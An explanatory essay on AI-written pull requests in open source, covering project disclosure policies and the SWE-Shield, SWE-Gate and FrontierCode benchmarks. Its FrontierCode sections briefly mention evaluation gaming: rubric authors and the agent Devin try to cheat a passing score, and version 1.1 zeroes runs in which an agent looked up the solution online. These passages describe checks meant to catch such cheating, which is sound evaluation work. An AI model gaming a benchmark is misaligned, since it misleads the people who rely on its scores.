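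The *AI policy* of Icechunk, a data-storage project, gives examples of what contributors may and may not write in a pull request. It rules out "This is what Claude came up with" but accepts a statement that an agent wrote the first draft and the contributor reviewed it thoroughly and understands it, even though the code could be identical in both cases.

Projects disagree about whether contributors should disclose their use of AI. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of policies require disclosure and 4.6% explicitly do not. The Linux distribution Fedora requires it when a significant part of a contribution comes from an AI tool (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*). A template in *Human Responsible* (AI Contribution Policies, 2026) forbids notes about AI tools but still requires contributors to test and understand every change. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud-computing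 projects, over half of respondents wanted contributors to always disclose AI assistance.

Disclosing AI use can help a reviewer decide how closely to check a patch, but it can also count against honest contributors. De Icaza submitted a small bug fix, already tested in production, to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot's maintainers rejected it under the project's AI rules. He argues that such rules encourage people to conceal their tools, and says his team will keep its other fixes in its own copy of the engine.

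The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) gives reasons for the project's stricter rules that would apply even to a patch with no faults. Reviewing is tedious, but volunteers find it rewarding when they are teaching somebody who may later become a maintainer, and they lose that reward if their feedback goes to a model instead. The foundation also doubts that heavy users of AI understand their code well enough to fix it.

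### Maintainers who run their own agents

Some projects refuse outside pull requests and have agents do the work instead. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

In late June 2026, the software company Vercel had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. It set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes, with a person doing the final merge. Four weeks later, these agents were writing 25 to 35% of the project's merged pull requests. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, said the team comes to trust a particular agent after writing its prompt themselves and seeing it succeed at a certain kind of bug.

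These maintainers evidently don't object to AI-written code. They want to choose the problem and know how the agent was set up, and they can't do either with a stranger's patch. A good bug report may be more useful. Hummingbird's *Our AI Policy* already tells contributors to the Swift web framework to file an issue instead if they don't understand their generated code.

### Newcomers and the cost of review

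Filtering by sender may shut out future maintainers. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used earlier trends in 294 repositories to estimate what the merge rate for one-time contributors would have been after the start of 2025 without widespread AI-assisted contributions. The actual rate was 18.18% lower. They warn that closing a project to outsiders saves reviewers' time now but cuts off the supply of new maintainers.

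The merge rate could have fallen because projects are turning away good newcomers or because one-time contributors sent more bad patches, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Knowing the contributor is also weak evidence that a change is safe. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict who can open pull requests, which reduces how many they receive. But Chiang (2026) notes in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that attackers published the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm from accounts that were already trusted.

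Maintainers who filter submissions reply that reviewing a patch now takes far more effort than submitting one. One respondent to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* called it unfair and unsustainable for a patch to save its author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Reviewing newcomers' patches also takes time from other contributors, and Lamb says established members of his community often wait weeks for him. He admits that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work, but is confident, without giving evidence, that motivated people will find a way.

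Some projects try to keep a way for newcomers to start contributing. Godot lets people with three or fewer merged pull requests send bug fixes and documentation, but they need permission for new features or major refactoring. Numba, a tool that speeds up numerical Python code, reserves its "good first issue" tasks for people learning the code base, and its *AI tools policy* forbids using AI on those tasks. DataFusion's limit of three also allows a newcomer's first pull request, although under Lamb's priorities that pull request may wait a long time for a review.

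## Benchmarks built from past review comments

Maintainers' comments on earlier patches also explain what they want. These comments often apply well beyond the patches that prompted them, because the reasons behind them, such as the need to support several kinds of database, still hold years later. Two groups of researchers have built benchmarks from such comments. SWE-Shield, from April 2026, uses language models to judge whether an agent's patch respects reviewers' past decisions. SWE-Gate, from September 2026, turns reviewers' requests into tests. Both also run ordinary tests, so they can count patches that pass those tests but ignore a reviewer's requirement.

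### How SWE-Shield extracts constraints from review threads

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for design constraints, which are requirements that limit how a programmer may solve a problem. For instance, a project might require certain functions to pass errors up to the code that called them instead of handling the errors themselves. The study covered Django and sympy from SWE-bench Verified and four projects from SWE-Bench Pro, including Ansible, a tool for managing servers. (This is a different group from the researchers behind *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS*.)

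The extraction has three steps:

1. A language model reads each review thread six comments at a time and notes every design problem, the suggested solution and the reason for it. It skips purely procedural requests, such as a request to bring the patch up to date with the main code.
2. A program compares the first and final versions of the patch. If the lines the reviewer commented on have changed, a model checks whether the new code does what the reviewer suggested. Reviewers often float an idea and then drop it, so this step separates the suggestions that contributors adopted from the rest, which stay in the collection as possible alternatives.
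3. The program groups suggestions that are close in meaning, with a small bonus for those from the same thread or pull request. A model then merges the suggestions in a group if they address the same problem.

Each constraint describes a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and when each solution applies. It also includes example code from the project. The process produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and accepted 90.4%.

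The researchers then identified which constraints were relevant to each issue. Some constraints came from the review of the pull request that had resolved the issue, so they were already linked to it. For the others, a model described the changes in the golden patch, and software searched the project's other reviews for constraints with a similar meaning. This gave 2,458 links. Two annotators examined every link, and a third settled their disagreements. They kept 1,787 links covering 495 issues, an average of about 3.6 constraints per issue.

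Both kinds of link start from the human solution. An agent that solves the problem differently may never face the decision a constraint covers, so the scoring has to allow for that.

### The Django `distinct()` fix

One of the Django issues stayed open for nearly ten years. Django can build a web form with a drop-down list of records from a database, and programmers can limit which records appear. Suppose a site lets people choose an article's editor from the users in its "Editors" and "Reviewers" groups. The database finds these users by matching users to groups, so anyone in both groups appears in the list twice. Wesseling reported the bug in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* and supplied a patch. Another user added that the form could crash if somebody picked one of the duplicates.

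The maintainers merged a fix that used `distinct()`, which makes the database compare the contents of rows and drop duplicates. PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django works with, can't compare columns of type `point` in this way. A user called urandom reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that the database immediately raised an error if a table had such a column. The maintainers removed the fix and reopened the issue.

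Wesseling later tried removing the duplicates in Python, and then grouping the rows by ID. In the review that settled the matter, developers compared three solutions. The first was `distinct()` again. The second, `dict.fromkeys()`, removes duplicates in Python after the database returns the rows. The third, `Exists()`, makes the database check for each user whether a matching group exists. The maintainers merged the third because it lists each user once without comparing `point` values.

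Even `Exists()` caused slow queries for some users. Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the new query took about 26 seconds on a site with 3.4 million users and an older version of MySQL. A Django maintainer could not reproduce the problem on a newer version and closed the report.

Yu and colleagues gave the original issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent's patch used `distinct()`, as the first human fix had, and passed every test in SWE-bench. They conclude that the project would not accept the patch.

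The case is partly a missed bug and partly an unwritten requirement. The patch crashes for some users, so in principle a test could catch it. But the test would have to run on PostgreSQL with an unusual type of column, and when a maintainer asked for such a test, Wesseling replied that it was hard to write. The project's discussions included the reason for avoiding `distinct()`, but the issue's description does not mention it.

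### How the judges mark a patch

Three language models separately compare each patch with each of its issue's constraints. Each model chooses one of three labels:

- satisfied, if the patch follows an acceptable solution;
- violated, if it contradicts one;
- neutral, if the constraint does not apply to what the patch changes.

A label of satisfied or violated needs two of the three votes, and otherwise the result is neutral. A patch counts as satisfying the design constraints only if it meets every one that applies, and as violating them if it breaks at least one. This standard is demanding because an agent that met each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all three only 51% of the time.

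How far the results can be trusted depends on the three models used as judges. At least two of them agreed in 95.25% of cases, but three judges picking labels at random would do so 78% of the time. As a better check, two experienced developers reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches. Their judgements matched the models' in 80.8% of cases, so roughly one verdict in five is open to dispute. The reported kappa of 0.79 is too high for 80.8% agreement over three labels, and may instead describe the agreement between the two developers.

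### Test results against design satisfaction

The table gives the results for seven combinations of agent and model. "None applied" means that every constraint was neutral.

| Model and source of the issues | Passed the tests | Satisfied the constraints | Violated a constraint | None applied | Passed and satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% | 35% |
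| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% | 30% |
| Kimi K2, Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-5, Pro | 30% | 41% | 39% | 20% | 14% |
| Kimi K2, Pro | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% | 5% |

(For GPT-5, Yu and colleagues give the satisfied and violated figures the other way round in one place. The order here matches their breakdown by test result.)

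All four models ran in the same agent setup on the Pro issues. The best model passed the tests three times as often as the worst, but better models were only slightly more likely to satisfy the project's constraints on how to fix the bug. Each model satisfied them in between 41% and 50% of its patches.

Together, the four models violated 377 different constraints on the Pro issues, but only 35 of these (9.3%) were violated by all four. In one Django case, a function that locks a file should have caught only `BlockingIOError`, which is raised when another program has already locked the file. The agent's patch caught `OSError`, a much broader class that includes unrelated failures, so a real problem could look like an ordinary locked file.

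Some test-passing patches that did not satisfy the constraints had not violated them either, because no constraint applied. Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on 77% of issues and also satisfied the constraints on 35%. The remaining 42% includes patches to which no constraint applied, so the published figures only establish that between 28% and 47% of its test-passing patches broke at least one constraint.

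The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how closely test results and design satisfaction go together. V is 0 when knowing one result is no help in predicting the other, and 1 when one result completely determines the other. The percentages for Gemini 3 Pro correspond to these counts:

| | Satisfied the constraints | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 84 | 103 |
| Failed the tests | 20 | 36 |

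With two rows and two columns, one multiplies the numbers along each diagonal, takes the difference, and divides it by the square root of the four row and column totals multiplied together:

V = |84 × 36 − 103 × 20| ÷ √(187 × 56 × 104 × 139) ≈ 0.08

A standard correction for small samples lowers this to the published value of 0.07. The highest of the seven values was 0.1157, which Yu and colleagues report as 0.11. They call the association negligible and conclude that passing the tests is a poor indicator of design compliance. METR's small trial in 2025 also suggested this.

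"Negligible" may be slightly too strong. In the counts above, 45% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied the constraints, compared with 36% of those that failed. Patches that passed also satisfied the constraints more often in six of the seven runs. With about 240 issues in a run, the result for Gemini 3 Pro is compatible with a true V as high as 0.2.

The calculation also has a flaw. The researchers write that they left out neutral cases, but their published values match the counts only if the "did not" column includes patches to which no constraint applied, of which Gemini 3 Pro had 51. V therefore compares full compliance with everything else and does not measure the link between passing the tests and breaking a constraint.

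### How SWE-Gate turns a comment into tests

SWE-Gate uses tests instead of a judge. Its developers start from a real review comment and restate it as a review constraint, a requirement that a test can check. They then build a repair task around it by putting a bug into the project's code and writing an issue that describes the bug as a user might. Each task has functional tests, which check that the bug is gone, and constraint tests, which check that the repair does what the reviewer wanted.

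A task also comes with two patches. The non-compliant patch fixes the bug in a natural way but ignores the constraint, while the golden patch, which is the benchmark's reference solution, fixes the bug and satisfies the constraint. The patches can be used to check that the two sets of tests measure different things.

Suppose a function called `read_size` turns "10MB" into a number of bytes, and a reviewer once wrote that a badly formed size must cause an error, never a default value. A SWE-Gate-style task could delete the line that removes spaces, so that "10MB " crashes. One patch restores the line. Another restores it but also catches every error and returns 0.

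| Version of the code | Functional test: "10MB " | Constraint test: "10MX" |
|---|---|---|
| With the injected bug | Crashes, so fails | Raises an error, so passes |
| Non-compliant patch | Returns 10,000,000, so passes | Returns 0, so fails |
| Golden patch | Returns 10,000,000, so passes | Raises an error, so passes |

If the non-compliant patch passed both tests, the constraint test would be useless. If it failed both, the constraint would be part of the bug.

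A language model screens the candidate tasks, and people then inspect every one that remains. The screening removes constraints that require a particular implementation and tests that check for something not in the constraint. OpenAI found the same two faults in SWE-bench Verified and called them narrow and wide tests. The inspectors also check that the constraint accurately reflects the original comment and that a programmer might plausibly write the non-compliant patch. This leaves 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

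### Three success rates

SWE-Gate evaluates four models. The strongest, GPT-5.5, wrote 227 patches that passed the functional tests, and 160 of these also passed the constraint tests.

- The functional success rate is the share of all tasks on which the patch fixes the bug: 227 ÷ 303 = 74.9%.
- The constraint-following rate is the share of those working patches that also meet the constraint: 160 ÷ 227 = 70.5%.
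- The joint success rate is the share of all tasks on which the patch does both: 160 ÷ 303 = 52.8%.

The third rate is the product of the first two. GPT-5.5 would have scored 74.9% on a benchmark with only functional tests, 22 points higher than its joint rate.

SWE-Gate calls a patch that works but breaks the constraint a hidden failure. Across the four models, 221 of the 644 working patches (34.3%) were hidden failures. The rate ranged from 29.5% for GPT-5.5 to 53.6% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model with only 28 working patches. The agents could see the constraint in all these runs.

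The developers kept only tasks with a tempting patch that breaks the constraint, and most real issues may have no such patch. The 34.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often working patches break reviewers' requirements in general.

### The hardest constraints

SWE-Gate sorts its constraints into overlapping categories. The largest, error semantics, covers when code should raise an error and what kind of error it should raise, and applies to 152 of the 303 tasks. The next largest covers data structure, metadata and types, and applies to 143 tasks.

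Among the three stronger models, working patches did worst on these:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering related cases as well as the reported one | 63.0% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| Cleaning up resources, such as open files | 62.5% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Encoding, escaping and quoting of text | 68.3% | 51.1% | 55.9% |
| Data structure, metadata and types | 68.3% | 60.7% | 64.1% |

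GPT-5.5 fixed the reported bug in 87.1% of the tasks in the first row, its highest functional success rate for any category, but more than a third of the working patches did not cover the related cases. Fixing only one of Django's two username validators would be the same kind of mistake. A patch that handles only the example in the issue will usually pass tests written from that example.

The models did better at preserving the order of items or arguments (75.0% to 79.6% of constraints met) and at distinguishing a missing value from an empty one (74.2% to 81.6%). Some categories are small. The percentages for cleaning up resources imply only 19 tasks, so a difference of one or two patches would change them noticeably.

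### When agents received the constraint

In both benchmarks, agents that were told the reviewers' requirements broke fewer of them but still broke some, so unstated requirements explain only part of the problem.

In SWE-Shield, the agents first wrote a patch as usual. The researchers then gave them the issue's constraints and told them to revise it, much as a reviewer would. The share of patches that violated a constraint fell for every model, from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.92% to 35.27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relative drop was between a tenth and a fifth, and at least 30% of every model's patches still violated a constraint. The test pass rate rose slightly for GPT-5 and fell for the others.

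In one revised patch, the agent missed the point of a constraint it had been given, which was to use the project's existing functions for finding a minimum or maximum whenever they were available. The revision mentioned those functions but did not give them priority, and in some cases the patch still ran the agent's own version of the same logic.

The comparison does not include agents that revised their patches without seeing the constraints, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of a second attempt. The judges' errors also limit how far the violation rate can fall, because better instructions to the agent will not stop a judge from wrongly marking a good patch as a violation.

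SWE-Gate's comparison is cleaner because only the constraint changed. Each model attempted all 303 tasks once with it and once without it. Each pair in the table lists the count without the constraint, then the count with it. The first counts come from the published percentages.

| Model | Working patches | Working and compliant | Hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 → 227 | 125 → 160 | 104 → 67 |
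| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 → 187 | 110 → 120 | 107 → 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 212 → 202 | 115 → 130 | 97 → 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 → 28 | 10 → 13 | 38 → 15 |
| All four | 706 → 644 | 360 → 423 | 346 → 221 |

Giving agents the constraint reduced hidden failures from 49% to 34% of working patches. It raised the constraint-following rate for every model, by between 10.2 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 25.6 points (GPT-4o-mini). GPT-5.5's rate rose from 54.6% to 70.5%.

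These gains look larger than they are, because the number of working patches also fell. Hidden failures fell by 125 in total, but joint successes, the patches that both worked and complied, rose by only 63. The difference of 62 is the drop in working patches. With the constraint, GPT-5.4-mini had 40 fewer hidden failures but only 10 more joint successes, and its functional success rate fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. GPT-5.5 had 37 fewer hidden failures and 35 more joint successes, so it lost only two working patches. The joint success rate is the fairest measure because its denominator doesn't change. It rose by 11.5 points for GPT-5.5 and by between 1.0 and 4.9 points for the others.

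SWE-Gate suggests that an extra requirement makes the repair more complicated and may steer an agent away from a simpler fix that would have worked. It also cautions that each model had only one attempt per task in each condition. GPT-5.4-mini's 9.9-point fall is hard to attribute to chance, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's 3.3-point fall could easily be chance.

Extra constraints do not always have this effect. *ANCHOR* (2026) is a benchmark of constraints such as which parts of the code to modify and in what order to work. Adding them raised task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 14 configurations, though some results fell. These constraints mostly govern how the agent works, whereas SWE-Gate's require the finished code to do more.

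GPT-5.5 has the best results of the four, but even with a constraint that briefly stated exactly what the reviewer wanted, about two-thirds of its hidden failures remained. Agents usually get less help than this, since a project's contribution guide lists dozens of rules and the agent has to work out which ones apply.

### A model's judgement or a synthetic bug

SWE-Shield uses real issues and can cover requirements that no test could check, such as reusing an existing function when a copy would behave identically. But its scores depend on language models that disagree with experienced developers about a fifth of the time. Shi and colleagues' raters also disagreed with each other, so human verdicts are an imperfect standard too.

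SWE-Shield also lacks a baseline of human patches like METR's. Yu and colleagues noticed that some golden patches broke design constraints but did not report how often. A satisfaction rate of 43% would be 52 points below the golden patches if they scored 95%, but only 17 points below if they scored 60%.

SWE-Gate gives the same patch the same verdict each time, and the golden patch shows that a perfect score is possible. But its bugs are artificial, and a language model helped create and screen the tasks, which the developers acknowledge may introduce bias. Its tests also can't detect an unnecessary edit that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. By design, SWE-Gate includes only constraints that a test can check, so its hidden failures are closer to the bugs *SWE-ABS* found with stronger tests than to complaints about readability.

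The two violation rates are not comparable because SWE-Shield checks each patch against several constraints, while SWE-Gate builds each task around one. Both benchmarks reuse comments that reviewers wrote about other people's patches, whereas for FrontierCode, maintainers wrote grading criteria in advance. Neither SWE-Shield nor SWE-Gate has tested the leading models of late 2026.

By design, SWE-Shield excludes simple style rules and SWE-Gate discards requests about formatting, naming and documentation. This is the largest omission in these benchmarks, and projects have many such rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 mandatory, machine-checkable rules from the contributor documentation of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects. Of these, 27% concerned documentation and another 20% concerned language and framework style. In the Claude Code pull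 requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, later commits also often dealt with documentation and style.

Reviewers seem to reject few good changes over documentation or style, so leaving these requests out matters less for predicting whether a project will merge a patch than for estimating how much work the patch leaves for the maintainer. An agent could get full marks on both benchmarks with a patch that has no documentation, follows none of the project's naming conventions and needs half an hour of tidying before anyone can merge it.

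## FrontierCode and grading by maintainers' criteria

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode by having open-source maintainers set tasks in their own projects and write down in advance what they would accept. Their criteria cover some of what SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate leave out, including formatting, unnecessary edits and the tests an agent writes. The first version came out in June 2026, version 1.1 by September, and version 2.0 in October.

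### Tasks and criteria

More than 20 developers from 36 projects built the original 150 tasks. Lu and colleagues report that each task took over 40 hours. The projects include Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and Mattermost, a team chat system. Some tasks combine the work of several pull requests, and others start from a free-form request.

The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, together with the project's general guidelines on testing, linting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code. The maintainers' criteria fall under six headings, or axes:

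- behavioural correctness: the patch solves the problem;
- regression safety: everything that worked before still works;
- mechanical cleanliness: the software builds, and the linter and formatter find nothing to correct;
- test correctness: the tests that the agent wrote check for the right behaviour;
- scope: the patch contains no unnecessary edits;
- code quality: the code is readable, well designed and in keeping with the project's conventions.

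Documentation and commit messages have no heading of their own, though a maintainer could cover documentation under code quality.

### Blockers and scores

The maintainer who writes a task marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result, poor performance or an edit outside the permitted files. Non-blockers cover matters like style and readability, which wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets.

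The rubric below, including its weights, is invented. It uses the earlier example of `read_size`, which crashes on "10MB " in a project that already has a helper called `clean_value`.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "10MB " correctly | Yes | 40 | Meets | Meets |
| Passes the existing tests | Yes | 20 | Meets | Meets |
| Changes only one source file and its tests | Yes | 10 | Meets | Fails |
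| Includes a test that fails on the old code | No | 15 | Meets | Meets |
| Uses `clean_value` | No | 15 | Fails | Meets |
| **Score** | | 100 | **85** | **0** |

Patch B meets criteria worth 90 points and Patch A only 85, but B gets nothing because it edited an unrelated file.

Cognition runs each model five times per task and averages the results. It also publishes a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. A model that wrote patches like A in three runs and patches like B in the other two would have a pass rate of 60% and a score of 51%.

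In a post on X, Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of tasks, before the changes in version 1.1. If both figures come from the same runs, the model lost 42.4 points to failed blockers and only 3.8 to everything else. A FrontierCode score therefore depends mostly on which criteria maintainers chose to make blockers. Patches that cleared the blockers earned about 93% of the available points on average, but they didn't necessarily meet 93% of the quality criteria, because the 93% includes any points attached to the blockers.

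### How each check works

Much of the grading relies on ordinary tests and shell commands. The grader copies the maintainer's test files into the project, runs them and then removes them. It also runs commands such as the project's build and linter, which must finish without an error.

The grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the unfixed code, where they must fail. For `read_size`, a test that uses "10MB " fails because the unfixed code crashes. A test that uses only "10MB" passes, so it would not have caught the bug and does not meet the criterion. Django and scikit-learn have the same rule for regression tests.

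This check is much weaker for new features. Any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist, even if the test ignores what the function returns. A test that can never pass would also meet the criterion, so the grader needs to run the agent's tests on the patched code too.

Scope checks let a maintainer limit a patch in three ways. The maintainer can list files that the patch may change, must leave alone or must delete. They can cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. They can have a language model check that the edits stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function. The invented forty-line repair of Django's username pattern would have failed a ten-line cap.

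Such caps suit a particular task better than Google's general advice about 100 and 1,000 lines, because the maintainer knows roughly how much code the task needs. A cap too close to the length of the reference solution could still reject a good but longer patch, which is the same fault OpenAI found in the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified.

FrontierCode handles narrow tests with a tool called mutagent. When a maintainer's test calls a function by a different name from the one the agent chose, mutagent uses a language model to edit the test or the agent's code until the two are compatible. The test then runs as usual. In OpenAI's pylint example, mutagent could replace `get_annotation` in the test with the agent's name for the function. The model might also repair a real fault in the code or weaken the test, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

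A language model grades conventions and readability by scoring the diff against a written prompt, and the score must reach a set threshold. One contributor estimated that models judge about 60% of the benchmark's roughly 3,000 criteria.

### Two patches that print the same warning

Cognition has published one task in detail, from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. Command-line programs can write results to standard output, and warnings and other messages to standard error. In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error.

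The task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that puts "warning:" at the start of a message and always writes to standard error, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output. The agent then has to use the function for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the new function. With invented message text, an acceptable version looks like this:

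```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test that checks the program's output cannot distinguish them. The second version fails the blocker and scores zero.

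Lu and colleagues object that the second version assumes `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` will always write to the same place. If a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole message there, but the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen.

This is a good reason for the requirement. Such a function lets the project change how it handles warnings in one place, and the second version partly defeats that purpose. The instructions also support the requirement, since the task is to use the function for every warning and the later lines are part of the warning. Another maintainer could follow the argument without sharing the first one's taste. A test could enforce the requirement by making `LOG_WARNING` write somewhere else and checking that the whole message goes there.

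However, the task specifies standard error as the destination, so the agent's assumption is correct for the program it was asked to write. The fault causes no harm unless somebody changes `LOG_WARNING`, and a programmer could correct it in a few minutes.

The requirement therefore seems sound, but making it a blocker is more like one maintainer's preference. Many reviewers would leave a comment and merge the corrected version the same day. FrontierCode gives the agent no such comment and scores the patch the same as one that doesn't compile.

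### Quality control

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, approves of asking whether a person would take ownership of a patch, but warns that this "invites a pile of subjectivity through the front door". Cognition acknowledges that rubrics are subjective, and its answer is a long procedure for testing them:

1. The maintainer decides how to check each criterion and writes down the reason for it. Tests are preferred wherever a fixed check is possible.
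2. The maintainer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. They also write a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat.
3. The maintainer writes four solutions of varying quality, meant to score anywhere from 0 to 100%, to confirm that the rubric separates better patches from worse ones.
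4. An experienced contributor reviews the task, usually over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher then does a final review. For a random subset, researchers also solve the task themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading fair.

The second step checks for both kinds of error that auditors found in SWE-bench's tests, and it should catch many of them before Cognition grades any model. It is less able to detect a blocker that other maintainers of the same project would consider optional, because a rubric can give consistent verdicts and still reflect one person's priorities. To measure such disagreement, two maintainers would have to mark the same patches separately, as the raters in Shi and colleagues' Google study did. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

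### What the 81% figure compares

Cognition's best-known figure for this procedure is 81%, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways. In their summary, they write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Later they write that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The second claim is broader because it covers more benchmarks and because misclassifications also include false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grader rejects. The figure could be true of both claims, but one doesn't follow from the other.

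In either form, the figure is a relative reduction and doesn't mean that FrontierCode is right 81% of the time. If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20 of every 100 wrong patches (an invented rate), FrontierCode would accept about 4. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken.

The 81% figure comes from an analysis of agents' runs, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which patches were actually correct. They also define both errors in terms of whether a solution works. The figure is therefore evidence that FrontierCode is better at telling working patches from broken ones, but it is little evidence of whether maintainers would merge the same working patches that the benchmark accepts.

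### Scores in June 2026

The June version had three sets of tasks. Diamond contained the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on each. On Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
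| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Since each set contains the one before, one can calculate the scores on the tasks that each set adds. Cognition reports only each model's best reasoning setting. Assuming that setting was the same on all three sets, Opus 4.8 averaged about 55% on the 50 tasks that are in Main but not Diamond and 87% on the 50 easiest, while Kimi K2.6 averaged about 28% and 79%. Both models could therefore satisfy maintainers' criteria on most of the easier tasks, and the announcement's headline score of 13.4% covers only the hardest third.

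With 50 tasks, a score of 13.4% could be off by about 5 points in either direction from the choice of tasks alone.

### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a run a score of zero if the agent consulted an online source containing the solution. Because the rules changed, Opus 4.8's 34.3% on the June version of Main can't be compared directly with later models' scores on version 1.1.

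Version 2.0, released on 27 October, changed much more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition ran eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
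| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

All eight models scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, but the top two lost about 10 points each, while the others lost between 19 and 27. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28.

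Extra blockers would lower scores even if each were no harder than before. Suppose an agent meets any given blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all of them on 60% of tasks with 10 blockers, but on only 49% of tasks with 14. So Opus 5.5's fall from 54.6% to 45.5% reflects a stricter benchmark, and a model that scores 45.5% on version 2.0 may well be better than one that scored higher on an earlier version.

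The October table also predates some current models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Cognition launched SWE-2.1 later that month.

### Stricter than a real merge

FrontierCode's standard is sometimes higher than the projects' own. In 60% of the original tasks and 80% of those in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project merged. Cognition explains that its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability, which it reported to the maintainers.

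Some of the merged patches in the 80% would presumably fail, as some golden patches did in METR's experiment, but others may differ from the reference solution for harmless reasons. FrontierCode has no adjustment like METR's golden baseline, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that projects would merge 45.5% of the model's patches. The score also combines correctness with the other criteria, so it can't be used to count the working patches that failed only on scope or design.

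The changed solutions have one clear benefit. A model that has memorised a merged patch can't rely on it to pass.

### Private tasks and a commercial maker

Cognition keeps almost all of the tasks private to keep them out of models' training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether other blockers are as debatable as the one for `LOG_WARNING`. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes the version 1.1 results it lists from Cognition's leaderboard. The models also run in different agent setups, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the scores compare setups as well as models.

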